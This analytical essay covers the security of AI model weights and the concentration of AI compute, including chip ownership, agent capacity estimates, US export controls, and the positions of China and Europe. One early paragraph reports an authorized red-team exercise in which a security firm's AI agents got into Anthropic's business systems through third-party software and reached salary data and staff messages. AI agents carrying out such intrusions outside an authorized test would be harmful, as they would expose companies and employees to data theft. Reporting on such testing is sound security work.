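On 30 September OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in one of its conference rooms. It traced the device to one of its engineers, dismissed the engineer and told the FBI, which made an arrest on 9 October. The engineer is charged with intercepting, or trying to intercept, private conversations. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The criminal complaint doesn't give a purpose for the recordings. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

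On 26 October the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's systems and report what they find (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT, and by Cathedral's account they reached salary data, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that they had reached a limited set of systems but said they never reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said Cathedral had overstated the national security implications and hadn't disclosed all of its testing. Cathedral said it had kept access to data to a minimum.

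Neither company found that anyone had taken weights, though both were reporting on their own security. The incidents illustrate RAND's point about ideas more than they illustrate weight theft, since a microphone in a meeting room or access to staff messages can expose remarks about how to train a model but not the model itself.

### Whether weight security matters less

Ord is right that the avoided training cost becomes less important. For the state in the table, that cost is $1 billion, a tenth of one year's spending on compute. The share falls further if spending on inference grows and spending on training doesn't.

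The state gains more from running a better model than from avoiding the training cost, because a better model makes all of its inference more productive. L therefore grows with the amount of inference. Take a state with half the leader's compute and a model four months behind. If costs fall fivefold a year, its compute does only 29% as much work as the leader's. After stealing the leader's model, it does 50% as much. The theft cuts the leader's advantage from about 3.4 times to 2 times, though chips still cap the gain, as Kidd argued.

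This reply depends on base models continuing to improve. In Ord's scenario, pre-training has levelled off, so new weights are only slightly better than old ones and L is small for everyone. That looked plausible in 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures from late 2026 show base models improving again, which makes a stolen copy more valuable to anyone with the chips to run it.

Ord's conclusion mostly holds for small groups. A small group that steals weights loses money on ordinary work and lacks the resources for long jobs. The exception is a harmful task that needs a few good answers from a model stronger than any open one. For such a task, a leak could do great damage within months.

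Developers who plan security around criminals would therefore stop the thieves with the least to gain and leave the weights exposed to states. Dean estimates that moving from security that stops syndicates to security that stops a top-priority state operation would take about 12 months even with government help, and most of the professionals polled thought companies would need that help. A RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards concluded that a working system for AI developers would need capable leadership, clear requirements, compliance checks and penalties.

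## Judging concentration: how much deployable capability hyperscalers and states hold

A state that steals a leading model or downloads an open one still has to run it. What it can do with the weights depends on how many chips it controls, and a few American companies own most of the world's AI chips.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by then totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents. Google owned about a quarter of that compute and Meta roughly a tenth.

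One company often owns the chips that another uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google and Meta use many of theirs to serve cloud customers or to choose ads and posts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The table's last column divides each developer's middle estimate by 16 million, Epoch AI's figure for the chips installed and running.

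| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38%. If new chips take six months to install rather than three, only 12 million were running, which raises their share to 51%.

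Compute is distributed more unevenly among countries than among companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be supercomputing powers, now play marginal roles. It adds that a supercomputer's location doesn't determine who uses it, because people can rent many of these machines remotely.

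Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted public cloud sites with AI chips in 2024 and found them in only 30 countries (cited in Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The United States and China together had 49 of these sites, and the rest of the world had 52.

### How fast capacity grows

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also counts memory and the links between chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Memory and these links matter for agents because agents work with long texts.

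Newer chips account for much of the difference, so the gain went to whoever bought them. A country with three-year-old chips can run no more agents than before. Shares measured in H100-equivalents therefore probably understate the position of the biggest recent buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. It also estimates that Anthropic's yearly spending is growing fourfold and OpenAI's threefold.

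Demand may be growing faster still. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that the number of tokens the world could generate with a fixed model was rising 3.4-fold a year, while the number people used was rising about tenfold. It predicted that large models would become more expensive and everyday users would move to smaller ones. Both growth rates are rough, and by late November rents for small clusters were falling.

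### From chips to agents

The same article provides figures for estimating how many agents a chip can run. It calculates how fast all 3.4 million of Nvidia's rack-mounted Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. Together, the chips could write 6 billion tokens a second if agents read 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, but only 500 million if they read 128,000 for every 1,000. At 35 tokens a second per agent, which Epoch AI takes as the slowest speed users will accept, each chip could run about 50 agents in the first case and four in the second.

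Lambda's test of GLM-5.2 on rented chips implies about five, even with shorter texts, so the lower figure is safer. A benchmark from Artificial Analysis replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can support per megawatt. Such measurements are a better basis for planning a data centre than this estimate.

SemiAnalysis estimates that a B300 chip costs its owner $2.26 an hour. At that rate, the large operator's $1 billion a year pays for about 50,500 chips running all the time. The example assumes that the mid-sized country has 1% of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 H100-equivalents (about 85,000 Blackwell chips). That total includes every chip in the country, whoever owns it, and the calculation assumes that none is training models.

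| | Large operator | Mid-sized country |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | 212,000 | 357,000 |
| Tasks a day, at one agent-hour (54 cents) each | 5.1 million | 8.6 million |
| Tasks a day, at ten agent-hours ($5.40) each | 510,000 | 860,000 |

The tenfold rise in inference per task leaves the ratio between the operator and the country unchanged, but it affects their people very differently. If the operator has 50,000 employees and the country has 20 million workers, the rise cuts each employee's share from about 100 tasks a day to 10, and each worker's from one task every two or three days to one every three weeks or so. The company can still give every employee an assistant, but the country has to decide which hospitals, ministries and firms come first.

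Growth can make up for the rise. Agent capacity will increase tenfold in about 18 months if it keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, or in about 29 months if it grows at the 2.6-fold rate of raw compute. The country benefits only if it buys enough new chips to keep its 1% share.

### Peak performance, volume and refusal

A few actors may be able to get the best possible result on one task, do most of the work that AI does, or refuse service to everyone else. Open weights affect each of these powers differently.

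Peak performance takes relatively little compute. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which would need about 2,400 chips at about four agents per chip. That is less than 3% of the mid-sized country's supply and 5% of the operator's, but both lacked OpenAI's unreleased model. Open weights offset this kind of concentration after a delay. Recently, they have trailed the best released models by four to eight months.

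The offset fails if the best results come to need far larger runs. Running a million agents would take about 238,000 chips, or 560,000 H100-equivalents, which is nearly all the compute that SpaceXAI had in December 2025. Neither the country nor the operator could run that many, whichever weights they held, but perhaps half a dozen companies could.

A country with 1% of the world's compute can do about 1% of the world's AI work, whether its models are open or closed. Free weights remove the model developer's profit from the price, but each task still takes the same amount of chip time. The country can do more than 1% only by using smaller models or choosing its tasks more carefully.

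Open weights do most to weaken the power to refuse customers. The developer of a closed model can cut off any customer, as Anthropic does with China. If one host refuses to serve someone an open model such as Kimi K3, they can switch to another. Cutting them off entirely would require chip owners to act together or a government to order them to.

### American export controls in December 2026

The United States has used that power against Chinese companies, though its policy has changed direction more than once. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China in 2022. It also reports that in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a strong chip one generation behind the best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received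 25% of the proceeds.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, began to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold to American users and required buyers to check who was using the chips remotely.

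The latest rule is much stricter about remote use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that since 19 November a data centre in any country has needed a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing controls through data centres in third countries.

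The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, so an American hyperscaler can build in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian company can.

Parties to existing arrangements have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or end the access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. It also reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks are holding back loans.

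### China's chips and China's models

China develops most of the leading open models but has perhaps a tenth of the world's compute. Its own factories can't close that gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. By the arithmetic above, it could run about 190,000 agents, slightly fewer than the large operator.

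Smuggling makes up some of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Nanos and colleagues say more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there, close to the 1.9 gigawatts of data centres that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

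The public evidence on how many AI chips reach China is indirect. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China, partly because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it shipped them. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, so the number of AI chips can't be calculated from the gap. Prices are better evidence, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary ones.

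This leaves China with strong model weights but limited capacity to put them to work. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Europe's plans

European governments want more compute on their own territory. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told EU leaders that Europe plans seven "gigafactories", large AI computing centres, for about €30 billion. She said the wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost at least €500 billion. According to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (November 2026), the EU's envoy for industrial AI has proposed, in a blueprint, raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15% by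 2030.

That is a very large increase, since all countries outside the United States and China together now hold about 18%. The money announced so far is small by comparison. The International Energy Agency, cited by ABC News, reported that capital investment by five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise a further 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Matching 15% of that would cost $105 billion a year, so the €30 billion (roughly $35 billion) would last four months.

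The comparison is crude, because the companies' budgets cover more than AI and private firms will also build in Europe. But if American hyperscalers own most of the new European data centres, Europe would gain capacity without control over who gets to use it.

### Whether a country can import models without chips

Leicht argued that a country needs its own chips to be an independent model importer. Part of the reasoning is that a country can live with depending on imports if it can stockpile them, but there are "no strategic intelligence reserves".

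Whether Leicht's claim is right depends on how much work a country wants AI agents to do. Suppose a government wants 100,000 agents running at all times for its hospitals, tax office and cyber defence. That takes about 23,800 chips, which cost their owner around $470 million a year. Many mid-sized countries could pay this, and they could use an open model for the work. If each task needed ten times as much inference, the bill would be $4.7 billion a year, and at a hundred times it would be $47 billion, which few could pay. The claim therefore becomes stronger as inference scaling goes further.

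Falling inference prices work against concentration, because a government whose needs stay the same could meet them with far fewer chips after two years. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, accepts that prices are falling but doubts that this makes countries independent. If cheap inference comes from foreign companies, a country depends on their platforms instead of on hardware, and its data passes through their servers.

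Under the November rule, Chinese companies that rent restricted chips abroad lose access after 90 days unless their hosts have a licence. A country that owns its chips is much safer, because they keep working if the supplier stops selling. Owned chips are therefore a partial reserve, contrary to Leicht's argument, although the reserve shrinks relative to everyone else's. If the world's agent capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, a country with 1% of it that could buy no chips for two years would end up with about 0.05%. It could still do more work each year by running better open models that fit on its old chips.

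A country that owns enough chips for its essential services can use imported models fairly independently. To use AI just as independently throughout its economy, at the level the leaders do, it would need far more compute than most countries have, and its supply of new chips depends on the US government.

### How much competition protects users

Some evidence points away from concentration. No company owns much more than a quarter of the world's AI compute, and owners rent to their rivals. The five developers in the first table probably used less than half of the total. Many developers also use open models, though large companies buy mainly from closed providers.

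Supply also looks ample for ordinary use. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers process about 5 billion tokens a second. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could serve all of those tokens with a model like Kimi K2.6, unless the requests were very long, as they are in long coding sessions, the work people pay most for.

However, compute could become more concentrated among its largest users. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Anthropic's spending is growing at about the rate this assumes. OpenAI's is growing more slowly, but each dollar buys more compute every year.

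That growth has to slow once the two companies run out of chips to take over from others. Until then, competition between the owners would protect other customers less than the number of owners suggests, because five hyperscalers can compete hard to sign two enormous tenants and leave little for smaller customers to rent.
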